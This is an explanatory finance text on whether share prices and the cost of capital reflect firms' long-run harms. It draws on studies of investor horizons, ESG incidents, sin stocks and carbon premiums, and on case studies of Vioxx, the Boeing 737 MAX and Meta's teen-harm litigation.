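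For the 20 industries most sensitive to age, between 1974 and 2003, one extra percentage point of yearly demand growth five to ten years away predicted an abnormal return 8.9 points higher in the coming year ($\delta_1 = 8.9$), while $\delta_0$ was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When DellaVigna and Pollet tested each future year separately, demand four to eight years ahead predicted returns and demand further away did not. They concluded that investors neglect information about demand more than roughly four to eight years ahead.

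Professional forecasts have a similar limit. Of 4,144 companies in a database of analysts' forecasts in 1990, 96% had an earnings forecast for two years ahead, but fewer than 10% had one for five years ahead. The database had no yearly forecasts beyond that.

The evidence on returns is weaker than the evidence on forecasts. Age groups change size slowly, so even 30 years of data contain few independent shifts. When DellaVigna and Pollet controlled for factors that affected all the industries in a given year, $\delta_1$ fell to 6.9 and was significant only at the 10% level. A strategy of buying industries with good distant prospects and shorting those with poor ones earned about 6% a year after adjustment for risk. Over the longer period from 1939, it earned about 4%, which could be due to chance. DellaVigna and Pollet also could not rule out that the returns were a reward for an unmeasured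 risk, although it is hard to see why such a risk would be related to demand seven years ahead but not two.

The strategy earned more from the shares it bought than from the ones it shorted, so the evidence that investors overlook distant good news is stronger than the evidence that they overlook distant losses, such as those from hidden harms. Investors may also pay more attention to a possible lawsuit than to a slow change in the number of teenagers.

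*Valuation Duration of the Stock Market* (2023), a later study of the market as a whole, also finds that foresight is limited. It reports that analysts' and investors' forecasts explain about three-quarters of the variation in the next year's growth in company earnings, but that they have only limited information about growth after that. This problem differs from inattention because most facts about a company's distant future are not available to anyone, whereas the birth figures were public and investors seem to have neglected them.

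In DellaVigna and Pollet's model, investors with short horizons still value the later years, which they estimate from a long-run average and an extrapolation from the years within their horizon. If a company has a profitable but harmful product, they project today's high profits past the date when the harm starts to reduce them.

The firm in the earlier example is worth 1,000 and has a 30% chance of losing everything in 15 years. Investors who consider the full 15 years and discount at 8% deduct 95 at the start, and the deduction grows to 175 by the eighth year. Investors with a seven-year horizon deduct nothing for eight years, then deduct 175 once the possible loss is seven years away. For those eight years, managers whose pay depends on the share price have no financial reason to fix the product, even if everybody knows about the harm.

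In 1984, DuPont's executives held share options and belonged to a bonus plan tied to earnings. If investors had known every future payment but looked only eight years ahead, the 2005 settlements would not have affected the share price until 1997. Edward Jefferson, chief executive at the time of the decision, had stepped down 11 years earlier.

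## Whether investors act on warnings that are already public

A medical journal may publish the first evidence of a harm years before the firm pays anything for it. If investors overlook this public warning, the firm's shares should later earn unusually poor returns.

### Three signals anyone could read

To test this, researchers choose a public signal, wait until it has come out, and then form an imaginary portfolio of the shares it favours. They often compare the portfolio's monthly returns with a four-factor model:

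$$R_{p,t} - R_{f,t} = \alpha + \beta\,MKT_t + s\,SMB_t + h\,HML_t + m\,MOM_t + \varepsilon_t$$

This four-factor model extends the market model used in event studies. It measures returns relative to a safe asset and adds factors for small firms ($SMB$), cheap firms ($HML$) and recent winners ($MOM$). The portfolio's average abnormal return is $\alpha$.

The best-known test uses good news, a list of the "100 Best Companies to Work For in America" based largely on staff surveys. The list first appeared as a book in 1984, and *Fortune* has printed it every year since 1998. *Does the stock market fully value intangibles?* (Edmans, 2011) examined what an investor would have earned by buying the companies on the list after publication. From 1984 to 2009, the portfolio returned 3.5% a year more than the four-factor model predicted and 2.1% a year more than other firms in the same industries. Over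 25 years, an extra 3.5% a year would leave an investor with more than twice as much money as without it. Old lists continued to predict returns, which suggests that investors took four or five years to fully price in the information.

Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, looked for warnings in the reports that listed American companies must file every quarter and every year. Companies usually start from the previous text, so when a passage changes there is often a reason. One way to measure the change is to turn each report into a list of word counts and calculate

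$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_w a_w b_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w a_w^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w b_w^2}}$$

where $a_w$ and $b_w$ are the number of times word $w$ appears in the old and the new report. Two reports with the same words score 1, and two with no words in common score 0. If "no material litigation" becomes "material litigation pending", the two phrases share two words out of three and score 0.67.

The companies that changed their reports most later did badly. Using filings from 1995 to 2014, a portfolio that bought firms with few changes and shorted those with many earned up to 1.88% a month in abnormal returns. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* gives a figure of 0.34 to 0.58% a month, or 4 to 7% a year, when large firms count for more. Changes to passages about lawsuits, risks or the top executives were especially informative.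 Baxter International, one of the study's examples, substantially rewrote its annual report in February 2010, including what it wrote about a troubled drug pump. Investors hardly reacted. That spring the American drug regulator ordered Baxter to recall the pump, and the shares fell sharply.

Weather records provide the third signal. In *Climate risks and market efficiency*, Hong, Li and Xu (2019) ranked 31 countries each year by their long-term trend towards drought, using an index that combines temperature and rainfall. Food companies in countries with worsening trends later had weaker profit growth, as expected, but also poorer share returns. Investors could have worked out the trend from public data but did not fully allow for it. In the working paper, Hong and colleagues report that shorting food shares in countries in drought and buying them elsewhere earned 9.2% a year from 1985 to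 2015.

### Risk, luck or neglect

Defenders of efficient markets can attribute these returns to some unmeasured risk, as they can with the birth figures, but for two of these signals, risk should have produced the opposite result. Companies exposed to drought, or with new lawsuits to describe, ought to be riskier, so investors should demand a higher return for holding them, yet these companies earned less. Risk could explain Edmans's result only if companies with contented staff were riskier than the rest. That is possible, since many are fast-growing technology firms, but comparing companies within industries removes some of that effect.

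The timing of the returns is also hard to explain as a reward for risk. Companies on the employers' list reported better earnings than analysts had forecast, and their shares rose more than usual on those announcements. If investors had already understood the value of a contented workforce, the earnings wouldn't have surprised them. Cohen and colleagues found that share prices didn't react when companies filed their altered reports, but moved later, when news or earnings revealed what the changes had meant.

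Luck is a better objection, at least for droughts. Suppose investors in 1985 made a sensible forecast of the climate and the next thirty years turned out drier. Food shares in the affected countries would then have done badly even though no one had neglected anything. The sample of 31 countries doesn't provide many independent tests of this, because their weather is related. The returns were larger in countries that had seen few droughts before the 1980s, which could mean that investors there were inexperienced with droughts or that their forecasts were sensible but turned out wrong.

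Later data support Edmans most directly. Hamid Boustanifar and Young Dae Kang extended the sample to 2020 and found that the listed employers still earned an extra 2 to 2.7% a year. Publicity doesn't seem to have ended investors' neglect, because an earlier draft of *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?* reported even stronger returns in 1998 to 2005, after *Fortune* had taken over the list. For droughts, *Climate Change Risk and Agriculture-Related Stocks* (2019) used a different climate index and confirmed the less doubtful half of the finding, that the trends predict company profits.

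The returns reported in *Lazy Prices* may have shrunk since it was published. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 signals that academics had found to predict share returns. The average return from trading on these signals fell by 58% after publication, partly because investors read the papers and partly because some of the original results were flukes. A similar fall would reduce the 4 to 7% a year in *Lazy Prices* to roughly 2 to 3%, and trading costs would reduce it further.

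### Firms that offend repeatedly

Unlike the signals above, the one used in *ESG Incidents and Shareholder Value* (Glossner, 2021) is a record of harm. It consists of news about environmental, social and governance (ESG) incidents, such as pollution, poor working conditions and price-fixing. Firms with many past incidents tend to have more in future, so a firm's record is a public warning.

Investors apparently gave public warnings too little weight. LeCompte reports in *Poor Firm Management and Stock Returns* that between 2007 and 2017, the third of American firms with the most incidents earned an abnormal return 3.5% a year lower than the third with the fewest, and that the gap in Europe was 2.5%. If an American firm stayed in the group with the most incidents for five years, its shares must have been about 16% overpriced at the start, relative to those of firms with the fewest.

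About three-fifths of the American gap arose on days when investors received new information. High-incident firms lost roughly 1.4% a year around their earnings announcements and another 0.7% when new incidents became public. Analysts had also been too optimistic about these firms' earnings. The gap was wider among firms whose shareholders had short horizons, consistent with the evidence that investors look only several years ahead. Glossner suggests in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary of the study (2021) that the resulting overpricing may be one reason such firms don't improve.

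Money flowed into ESG funds for much of this decade, which could have raised the prices of clean firms relative to others even if no one misjudged future profits. The inflows would not explain the analysts' errors, but they could account for some of the two-fifths of the gap that arose on ordinary days.

Some investors respond to an incident by putting pressure on managers instead of selling. In *Incident-Driven ESG Engagement*, Liang, Sun and Tham (2026) obtained the private records of a large European asset manager and found that bad news prompted it to contact the company concerned and that company's competitors. Incidents revealed weaknesses the asset manager had not known about, so even this fairly diligent investor was often reacting to harm that had already happened.

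### Vioxx and the 737 MAX

Averages over thousands of firms can't show why investors didn't act on a particular warning. The warnings about Merck's painkiller Vioxx, Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and Meta's effect on teenagers have clear dates, so each company's share price can be compared with the American stock market. These comparisons leave out dividends.

| Company and period | Share price | S&P 500 index |
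|---|---|---|
| Merck, year in which the first heart data came out (2000) | +39% | −10% |
| Merck, end of 2000 to the eve of the withdrawal | about −50% | −16% |
| Merck, day of the withdrawal (30 September 2004) | −27% | 0% |
| Merck, eve of the withdrawal to the end of 2007 | +29% | +32% |
| Boeing, eve of the first crash to the eve of the second | +18% | +3% |
| Boeing, two trading days after the second crash | −11% | +2% |
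| Boeing, eve of the second crash to the end of 2019 | −23% | +18% |
| Meta, eve of the report on teenagers to the Los Angeles verdict | +58% | +48% |
| Meta, two trading days after the verdict | −12% | −3% |

In November 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a trial of about 8,000 patients in which 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and without a placebo group the trial couldn't show whether that explained the difference. Three cardiologists warned of the risk in another leading journal in August 2001, the regulator reprimanded Merck for playing it down that September, and the drug's label carried the heart data from April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among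 patients taking it as among those taking a placebo.

Merck's shares had halved by then, but the heart data probably explain only a small part of the fall. Merck was losing patents on several big drugs, and two of its most promising new ones failed in 2003. Price moves on the dates of the warnings don't show how investors reacted to them either. The regulator's letter, for example, is dated 17 September 2001, when the New York Stock Exchange reopened after the terrorist attacks and nearly all stocks fell.

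The withdrawal itself took about $27 billion off a company worth $100 billion, but investors may already have deducted part of the loss. If they had put the chance of a withdrawal at 20%, they would already have deducted about $7 billion of a full loss of about $34 billion. That 7% discount would be impossible to detect in a share price that had moved so much for other reasons.

In 2007 Merck agreed to settle most of the injury claims for $4.85 billion, and by the end of that year its shares had nearly caught up with the index, partly because of new products. Ignoring the warnings therefore looks like less of a mistake for investors than selling on the day of the withdrawal. David Graham, a scientist at the drug regulator, and his co-authors estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The settlement comes to between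 $35,000 and $55,000 per estimated case.

A Boeing 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing's shares fell 6.6% that day, while the index fell 0.7%. Within about two weeks, newspapers had reported that a single faulty sensor could cause the aircraft's software to push its nose down, and that Boeing had not told pilots about the software. The shares then climbed to a record at the beginning of March 2019. On 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

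Before the second crash, investors had some reason for calm, since Boeing had promised to fix the software within months and had reported excellent results in January. A 10% chance of a grounding that cost $40 billion would have justified a discount of $4 billion, or 1.7% of the company's value. Investors also didn't know that in December 2018 the American aviation regulator had estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. This was the most alarming number, and the public didn't learn of it until a year later.

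The reaction to the second crash is harder to defend as accurate. Boeing's stock lost about 13% relative to the market in two days, then fell nearly 30 percentage points further behind over the rest of the year. Some of the later decline reflected new information, as regulators kept the aircraft grounded for far longer than Boeing had predicted and the company estimated its costs at more than $18 billion. But investors seem to have trusted Boeing's timetable for too long.

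### Meta and harm to teenagers

The alleged harm to teenagers from Instagram and Facebook is gradual, unlike a heart attack or a plane crash. If real, it would be a proxy failure. Meta, which owns both platforms, earns more from advertising when people scroll for longer, so it tuned its products to raise measures of engagement such as time spent and return visits.

On 14 September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* described internal research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had taken from Facebook. According to one presentation, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook's share price did not change that day, while the index fell 0.6%. On 4 October, the day after Haugen appeared on television, the shares fell 4.9% and the index 1.3%, but Facebook and Instagram also went offline for about six hours. The following day Haugen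 testified to the Senate, and the shares rose 2.1%, twice as much as the index.

Two years later, dozens of states sued Meta. Its shares fell 0.5% while the market rose 0.7%. Much larger moves in its share price in these years had other causes. In 2022 the shares lost 64%, against 19% for the index, as Apple restricted tracking of iPhone users, TikTok drew users' attention away and Meta spent heavily on virtual reality.

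In October 2025 Meta told investors that trials over youth-related issues scheduled for 2026 "may ultimately result in a material loss". Cohen and colleagues found this sort of sentence informative. Meta's shares fell 11% the next day, but Bloomberg's *Tech Stocks Slide on Meta's Big AI Spending Plans* (2025) attributed the fall to the company's plan to borrow for artificial intelligence.

#### The verdicts of March 2026

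Investors reacted strongly to the warning only when juries ruled against the companies. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. Later, on 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media. It awarded $6 million, including $4.2 million from Meta.

The next day Meta's shares fell 7.9% while the S&P 500 fell 1.7% (Alarcon 2026, *US Stocks Close Sharply Lower*). They lost nearly 4% more the day after, according to Yahoo Finance's *Meta Stock Tanks 12% in Just Two Days After Legal Losses*, while the S&P 500 fell another 1.7%. Over the two days Meta lost about 8% relative to the S&P 500 and 7% relative to the Nasdaq, which contains more technology companies. Meta was worth around $1.5 trillion, so this relative loss came to $105 billion to $125 billion, some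 300 times what the juries had awarded. Alarcon also mentions news of layoffs at Meta on the first day, so the verdicts may not explain the whole loss.

Hardly any of this can have reflected new information about teenagers, since the internal research had been public for four and a half years. Investors had learned something about the law. Section 230, an American statute, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, but the plaintiffs had blamed the product's design. *Investors wary as Meta faces potential wave of litigation* (Varghese and Rooprai, 2026) reported fears that thousands of other plaintiffs could now do the same and that Meta might have to change how its apps work. In the earlier notation, $q$ had risen sharply and $L$ had grown.

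24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta Platforms Falls 3%* (2026) reported that Morningstar, an investment research firm, called the fall overly punitive and kept its estimate of the shares' value at $850, when they traded at about $548. On 1 July the shares rose 8.8% after a rumour of new revenue from a cloud computing business, while the index fell 0.2%, according to Reuters. That one-day rise was as large as the two-day fall after the two verdicts.

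#### What the states settled for

Investors barely reacted to the summer's legal news. In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, and the shares fell by less than half a per cent in after-hours trading. Ortutay and Yu (2026), in *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, put the total for that case at $942 million, about six days' profit for a company that earns about $60 billion a year.

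A trial of claims by 29 states against Meta began on 18 August. Mekelburg (2026), in *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins*, reports that Meta calculated it could face penalties of up to $1.4 trillion, nearly its whole market value, while a lawyer for California suggested $193 billion. Eight days after the trial began, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing.

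Meta (2026) put the price at about $18 billion over ten years. Some $5.3 billion of this is payable only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay matching sums, so the firm commitment is $12.7 billion. In ten equal yearly payments starting in 2026, and at the 8% discount rate of the earlier examples, it is worth

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{1.27}{(1.08)^k} \approx 9.2 \text{ billion dollars}$$

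or 0.6% of the company. Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day of the settlement, while Alphabet, which owns YouTube, fell 1.4% and Snap, whose app is popular with teenagers, fell more than 8%, as The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026) reported. These are raw changes, but Snap's is too large to put down to an ordinary day in the market. Investors apparently thought the new rules would hurt a smaller competitor more than the company that had agreed to them.

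#### Neglect or good judgement

An investor who had foreseen this settlement exactly in September 2021 should have marked Meta's shares down by only 0.6% in response to the leak, so investors who did nothing were nearly right by that standard. Five more years of discounting reduce the $9.2 billion to $6.3 billion, and Meta was worth just over $1 trillion at the time of the leak.

Judging investors by the settlement alone is too kind to them, because the case could have ended differently. If there had also been a 10% chance of losing California's $193 billion, the average loss would have been about $28 billion in 2026, or $19 billion in 2021. That is still less than 2% of Meta's value. Large penalties were a real possibility. In October 2026 a court in New Mexico, a state of about two million people, ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate privacy case over the Cambridge Analytica scandal,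 which broke in 2018. Jurors had found more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer law (Compton, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $25B after jury finds it misled users*). Meta plans to appeal.

The total that social media companies will pay for harm to teenagers is also still unknown. More than 3,000 personal injury claims against them were pending when the states' trial began, and in October Meta settled with another teenage plaintiff during a trial, according to Claims Journal. The extent of the harm is uncertain too. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though it may well injure some of them. Investors who doubted in 2021 that anyone could prove such harm in court had good reason to, but juries have since found it proven.

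Investors' long lack of reaction therefore looks more like a fair guess about Meta's costs than like neglect. But the fall in Meta's stock price in March 2026 suggests that few investors had thought hard about a claim based on product design, even though the states had been investigating that issue since 2021.

A markdown of 1 or 2% would have made little difference to Meta's managers, because it would have been hard to distinguish from the stock's ordinary price movements, and more scrolling continued to raise revenue. The changes to the product came from a settlement with the states. It leaves personalised feeds and targeted advertising in place, but teenagers in the participating states get a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, and the apps are closed to them by default between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also share data, with users' consent, with an independent research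 foundation, which may eventually show what effects the years of scrolling had.

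## Whether harmful firms pay more for capital

A low share price matters to managers when the firm needs to raise money. If the firm sells new shares to build a factory, it gets less for each one and has to give up more of its future profits. If investors demanded a higher return from harmful firms, those firms would pay more for capital than their competitors, possibly years before any court case.

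### Expected and realised returns

Suppose a firm will pay its owners 80 a year forever. If investors demand a return of 8% a year, the firm is worth 80/0.08, or 1,000. If they demand 10% because the product worries them, it is worth 80/0.10, or 800. Someone who buys at 800 can expect to earn 10% a year, so for a given stream of payouts, a lower price means a higher expected return.

Investors can pay less for a harmful firm without raising its cost of capital. In the earlier example, they paid about 905 instead of 1,000 for a firm with a 30% chance of losing everything in 15 years. They still expected to earn 8% a year at that price, because the deduction just covered the average loss. Investors may also want a risk premium if the loss would hit many firms at once, as a carbon tax would, because they can't avoid it by spreading their money across firms. A lawsuit against one firm matters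 much less to an investor who owns shares in 500 firms.

A boycott can have the same effect. If some investors refuse to own a firm, the others have to hold more of it, and they will do so only at a lower price.

Researchers can't observe what investors expect, so they often use realised returns, meaning what the shares actually earned. These can be very misleading. Suppose investors in the firm above start to demand 10% instead of 8% during one particular year. Shareholders who began the year with 1,000 end it with a payout of 80 and shares worth 800, so their return is

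$$\frac{80 + 800}{1{,}000} - 1 = -12\%$$

From then on, shareholders earn 10% a year. A researcher who looked only at the bad year might conclude that investors accept poor returns from harmful firms, even though the firm's capital has just become more expensive. Even a long sample may not correct the mistake, because shareholders who keep their shares need about 11 more years to catch up with someone who earned 8% throughout.

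High realised returns can also mislead, as a comparison of two firms shows.

| | Firm with expensive capital | Firm with better profits than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Payout that investors expect | 80 | 80 |
| Return that they demand | 10% | 8% |
| Price at the start and end of the year | 800 | 1,000 |
| Actual payout | 80 | 100 |
| Realised return | 10% | 10% |

Investors in the second firm might have expected a regulator to act, or underestimated how much money the firm saves by polluting. If they make the same mistake every year, the mispricing will look like a risk premium. CEPR's *Why carbon emissions are associated with higher stock returns* warns that people tend to choose whichever explanation suits them, and treat polluters' high stock returns as evidence that pollution makes capital expensive.

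### Tobacco, alcohol and gambling

The longest record comes from companies whose harms are well known. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) studied 193 American tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies, often called sin stocks. Between 1980 and 2006, institutions held about 23% of a sin company's shares, compared with 28% for similar companies in businesses such as food, soft drinks and hotels. Pension funds, universities and insurers have to consider public opinion when they invest. Mutual funds and hedge funds, which have more freedom to buy whatever is cheap, did not hold significantly less.

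From 1965 to 2006, sin stocks earned an abnormal return of 0.26% a month, or about 3% a year, relative to similar companies under a four-factor model. A comparison of individual firms gave 0.29% a month. Tobacco companies may have done unexpectedly well in court during these years, but excluding them only lowers the individual-firm figure to 0.21%, which is significant only at the 10% level. Sin stocks in Canada and seven European markets beat other shares by 2.5% a year.

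Since a run of good news could also produce high returns, Hong and Kacperczyk looked at prices as well. Relative to their earnings or book value, sin companies were 15 to 20% cheaper than other firms with similar characteristics. To convert this discount into a return, they used the formula for a payout that grows at a steady rate $g$:

$$P = \frac{D_1}{r - g}$$

With $r$ at 12% and $g$ at 4%, the price is 12.5 times next year's payout. If the price is 17% lower, at about 10.4 times the payout, $r$ must be about 13.6%. The discount therefore implies that sin companies pay about 1.6 percentage points a year more for capital, which the paper rounds to 2.

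Tobacco is also a rare case in which a penalty can be seen forming. Alarming reports about smoking began to accumulate in 1947, and in 1965 Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets. Between those years tobacco shares lagged the market by about 3% a year, or some 40% in total, and their high returns came later. This is consistent with investors gradually demanding higher returns from the industry, although Hong and Kacperczyk caution that much else changed in the tobacco business over those 18 years.

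In *Sin Stocks Revisited*, Blitz and Fabozzi (2017) argue that sin itself does not explain the high returns on sin stocks. From 1963 to 2016, American alcohol, tobacco and weapons companies earned 0.47% a month more than expected from their exposure to the market. But profitable companies and companies that invest little tend to earn high returns in general. Once Blitz and Fabozzi allowed for these two patterns, the extra return disappeared in both America and Europe.

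Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021), in *Shunned Stocks and Market States*, reached the opposite conclusion to Blitz and Fabozzi. They studied only tobacco, alcohol and gambling stocks, controlled for seven factors, and still found an extra return of 0.43% a month between 1963 and 2018. The extra return was larger after 2009, when ethical investing was growing. Part of the disagreement may come from which firms were included and how they were weighted. Blitz and Fabozzi included weapons makers, had no separate gambling data in their longest sample, and gave large companies more weight, whereas Hong and Kacperczyk weighted all companies equally.

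Controlling for profitability and investment may remove part of the effect being tested. A firm that pays more for capital has to turn down its less profitable projects, so it tends to invest little and earn high profits on what it invests. The sin premium therefore remains plausible, but it could compensate investors for the risk of lawsuits as well as result from a boycott.

### The dispute over carbon

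Greenhouse gas emissions are closer to a long-run harm, because their damage builds up over decades and mostly affects third parties. Researchers divide a company's emissions into three kinds. Scope 1 emissions come from its own operations, scope 2 from producing the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 from its suppliers and the use of its products.

Bolton and Kacperczyk (2019), in *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?*, combined emissions figures from the data company Trucost with the returns of American shares from 2005 to 2017. In essence, they estimated

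$$R_{i,t} = a + b \log E_{i,t} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

where $R_{i,t}$ is the return on share $i$ in month $t$, $E_{i,t}$ is the company's total emissions, and $b$ measures the carbon premium. An increase of one standard deviation in scope 1 emissions went with returns 1.8% a year higher. The figures for scope 2 and scope 3 were 2.9% and 4.0%. They later reported the same pattern in most countries, using 14,400 firms, in *Global Pricing of Carbon-Transition Risk* (2023).

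They concluded that investors were demanding compensation for the risk that governments would restrict emissions. A boycott didn't fit the data, because institutions chose which polluters to avoid by emission intensity (scope 1 emissions divided by sales), which had no significant relation to returns. The institutions also avoided polluters almost only in oil and gas, utilities and the motor industry.

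That last result is awkward for the risk explanation too. If a government taxes carbon at $\tau$ per tonne, the tax takes up a share of the firm's sales equal to

$$\frac{\tau E}{S} = \tau \times \text{intensity}$$

where $S$ is sales. A company with twice the emissions and twice the sales pays twice the tax, but it also has twice the revenue to pay it from. Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?*, point out that a company could halve its total emissions by splitting into two companies, without any change to the atmosphere. Bolton and Kacperczyk's defence is that regulators are more likely to target the activities with the largest total emissions, and that intensity is a noisier measure of the risk.

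#### Estimated emissions and late data

Aswani and his co-authors also questioned the data. In their sample of 2,669 American companies from 2005 to 2019, over 70% of the emissions figures were Trucost's own estimates for companies that had disclosed nothing. These estimates depended heavily on company size, with a correlation with sales of 0.73 for scope 1, compared with 0.25 for disclosed emissions. The premium appeared for estimated emissions, with little sign of it for disclosed ones. The original result may therefore arise because growing companies tend to earn high returns. Bolton and Kacperczyk have suggested instead that disclosure reduces uncertainty, so investors demand lower returns from companies that disclose. That could explain the missing premium, but not why emissions intensity has no effect even among companies that disclose nothing.

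Timing may be a more serious problem. If a cement maker has an unexpectedly good year, it will produce more cement and more carbon dioxide, and its shares will probably rise. Emissions and returns in the same year will therefore be correlated even if no investor cares about carbon. Zhang (2024), in *Carbon Returns across the Globe*, found that investors typically receive American emissions data ten months after the year ends. When Zhang used only data already available to investors, the premium turned negative. A column by Verdickt describes similar criticism in *The Illusion of the Carbon Premium*, a recent paper by Markwat, Hanauer and Swinkels.

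| Study | Sample | Measure of emissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolton and Kacperczyk | US, 2005–2017 | Total | High emitters earned 1.8 to 4.0% a year more per standard deviation |
| Bolton and Kacperczyk | US, 2005–2017 | Per dollar of sales | No premium |
| Aswani and colleagues | 2,669 US firms, 2005–2019 | Total, estimated by Trucost | Premium |
| Aswani and colleagues | Same | Total, disclosed by the firm | Little evidence of a premium |
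| Zhang | US, 2009–2021 | Per dollar of sales, available to investors | High emitters earned 0.39% a month less for scope 1 and 0.27% less for scope 2 |
| Zhang | Worldwide | Same | No significant difference |

#### Why green shares rose

Zhang's negative figures are not evidence that polluters had cheap capital, just as the −12% year in the earlier example was not. Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2021), in *Dissecting Green Returns*, argue that shares in American companies with low environmental impact ("green" shares) beat shares in polluters ("brown" shares) in the 2010s because people became more worried about the climate than investors had expected. Growing concern raised the price of green shares relative to brown ones, which produced high realised returns on green shares but lowered their expected returns from then on.

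They tested this by splitting the realised return into parts:

$$\text{realised return} = \text{expected return} + \text{effect of new climate concern} + \text{effect of earnings surprises} + \text{chance}$$

After removing the two middle terms, they estimated that green shares had lower expected returns than brown ones. They reached the same conclusion by calculating the rate of return that would reconcile share prices with forecast profits. German government bonds provide a cleaner comparison, because the government issues green bonds alongside otherwise almost identical ordinary "twins". The green bonds had lower yields, but for a time they earned more than their twins because the yield gap widened and their prices rose.

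The results for shares depend on how well researchers measure changes in concern about the climate. If the measure misses part of the change, the estimate of green shares' expected returns will include some of their unexpected gain. But that error would make their expected returns look too high, so it can't explain the finding that they were lower.

Even where high emitters' shares have earned higher returns, mispricing may be part of the reason. Atilgan, Demirtas and colleagues (2023) found in *Does the Carbon Premium Reflect Risk or Outperformance?* that these companies reported better earnings than analysts had forecast, and that their shares rose on the news. The three-day periods around the four yearly earnings announcements accounted for 20 to 40% of the annual premium, although they make up only about 5% of the trading year. As with the best employers, a reward for risk can hardly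 explain that timing. The researchers attribute this part of the premium to an "unpriced externality", meaning that investors had underestimated how profitable it would be to pollute at other people's expense. Risk may still explain some of the rest.

More recently, Crosignani, Osambela and Pritsker (2024) used what they consider a better test and found that investors price emission intensity, but mostly in a few industries with extremely high emitters. *The Network Origins of the Carbon Risk Premium* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 85% of the premium to a company's links with suppliers and customers and the rest to its own emissions. If that is right, both sides of the older dispute used a poor measure of risk.

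Polluters in general now seem unlikely to face a penalty of several per cent a year in their cost of capital. A smaller penalty is plausible, particularly for the heaviest emitters and in countries with strict climate policies. Zhang found signs of a premium in those countries after controlling for unexpected events.

### What an ESG rating can reveal

An investor who wants to avoid harmful companies has to know which ones they are, and many rely on ESG ratings. A rating agency scores a company on dozens of topics, such as emissions, working conditions and board structure, and combines the scores:

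$$\text{rating} = \sum_j w_j I_j$$

Here $I_j$ is the score on topic $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight the agency gives it. Agencies can disagree about which topics to include, how much weight to give them, or how to measure them. One agency may judge working conditions by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from employees.

Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the ratings of six large agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, at which one agency's ratings explain only about 29% of the variation in another's. Differences in measurement caused 56% of the disagreement, the choice of topics 38%, and the weights given to them 6%. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if investors agreed on what matters to them, because agencies often score the same aspect of the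 same company differently. Agencies that rated a company highly overall also tended to give it better scores on individual topics.

Disagreement among rating agencies weakens any boycott, since funds that use different agencies will avoid different companies. It also makes a good rating less valuable to managers. A company that cleans up its factory may improve its score with one agency and see no change at another.

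A rating's most important contribution on a hidden harm is information the company has not disclosed. Carbon data suggest that ratings often contain little of it. Aswani and his colleagues cite a comparison of data providers in which the correlation between their emissions figures was about 0.97 when companies had published the numbers, but only 0.66 when the providers had to estimate them. An estimate based on a company's industry and size also can't distinguish a careful chemical plant from a careless one of the same size.

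If an agency had asked DuPont about its environmental policies in 1984, the company probably would not have mentioned the PFOA in its neighbours' tap water. Agencies are better at collecting scattered public information, such as fines and news reports.

Firms with low ESG ratings may still pay more for capital. *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (Advisor Perspectives, 2022) cites a 2019 study in which companies one standard deviation worse on ESG characteristics had expected returns 0.13% a month higher, or about 1.6% a year. Yet Glossner found that the companies with the most reported incidents earned less than others. Both results could be right, because ratings also cover policies and disclosure, and investors can dislike a low rating while giving too little weight to actual incidents.

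### Whether dearer capital changes conduct

According to *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2023), if a large group of investors sells all its shares in polluting companies, the share prices must fall to attract other buyers. Lower share prices mean a higher cost of capital, which makes fewer of the companies' projects worthwhile, so the companies should grow more slowly.

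The effect depends on how large a discount the buyers need. In a simple model where all investors tolerate risk equally and clean and dirty shares are equally volatile, the cost of capital for dirty companies rises by roughly

$$\Delta r = \pi \times d \times \frac{w}{1-w} \times (1 - \rho^2)$$

where $\pi$ is the ordinary risk premium on shares, $d$ is the dirty companies' share of the market, $w$ is the share of wealth that boycotts them, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the returns of clean and dirty companies. If clean and dirty shares always moved together, $\rho$ would be 1 and the boycott would have no effect, because the remaining investors could swap one for the other without taking on any extra risk.

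In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025), Berk and van Binsbergen say that socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth and target about a quarter of companies, and that the returns of targeted companies and other companies have a very high correlation. With a correlation of 0.93 and a risk premium of 6%, the simple formula gives an increase in the targeted companies' cost of capital of 0.41 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), close to their own estimate of 0.44. For a firm that pays out $80 a year and is worth $1,000 at an 8% cost of capital, a rise of 0.44 basis points lowers its value by about $0.55.

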